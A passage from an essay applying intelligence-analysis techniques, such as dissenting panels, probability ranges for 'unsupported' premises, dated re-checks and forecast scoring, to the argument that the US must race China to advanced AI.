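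A better remedy is to invite people who really disagree. For premise 2, the group could include an Nvidia engineer and an official who helped write the chip controls, who have opposing interests. They should write down their ratings before they meet, because Coulthart found that working face to face makes people less creative. The group can be small, since in Mandel's experiment most of the reduction in error from averaging came with the first three people.

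A sceptic may wrongly treat a lack of evidence that China is racing as proof that it isn't, and an advocate may wrongly treat it as proof of secrecy. Before searching, analysts should write down how likely they would be to find evidence if the premise were true. For example, suppose an analyst thought there was a 40% chance that China had stolen the weights of a leading American model, and that the public would learn of only one such theft in ten. The lack of a documented case should lower the estimate only to about 38%. A large Chinese AGI project would be much harder to hide, so a lack of evidence for one should lower the estimate more.

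Readers may take "unsupported" to mean "false", especially if they see the rating without its explanation. Words for uncertainty are often misread in this way. In 1951 an American intelligence estimate called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, asked colleagues who had worked on it what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

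Treating an unsupported premise as false changes the result for the race argument, which needs premises 1 and 2 and at least one of premises 3 and 4. If premises 1 and 2 are each 70% likely and premises 3 and 4 have no chance of being true, the argument has no chance of being right. If premises 3 and 4 are instead each 10% likely, and all four premises are independent, the argument has a 9% chance of being right. At 40% each, the chance is 31%. An analyst might call a premise unsupported at any probability from 10% to 40%, so it is safer to publish a range of probabilities with the rating. Rating the opposite claim also helps. If "a small lead is decisive" and "no lead could ever be decisive" are both rated unsupported, a reader can see that neither is a finding.

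Finally, analysts may do the check once and never repeat it. Someone checking premise 4 at the end of 2023 would have seen that GPT-4 had been in first place for nine months, and might reasonably have concluded that the leader was pulling away. Since then the lead has changed many times. A check of premise 2 in October 2026 would have been out of date by the end of November, after Washington restricted the renting of chips abroad. Dating each rating makes an old check easy to recognise, and someone should be assigned to review it on fixed dates and whenever a signpost appears. Artner and colleagues cite a CIA paper that revisited scenarios from the year before as an example of good practice.

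Repeating a check also lets analysts find out how good their judgment was. Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026), in *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, argue that combining structured techniques with forecasting methods would improve judgments about the future. For the race argument, analysts could give each signpost a deadline and a probability. Suppose they put a 30% chance on American or British government testers finding, by the end of 2027, that the best new Chinese models are more than a year behind. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the probability and the result, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Their forecast would score 0.49 if the testers found this by the deadline and 0.09 if they didn't, with lower scores being better. One score shows very little, but after 20 or 30 signposts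 the analysts would know whether their probabilities had been better than guesses.
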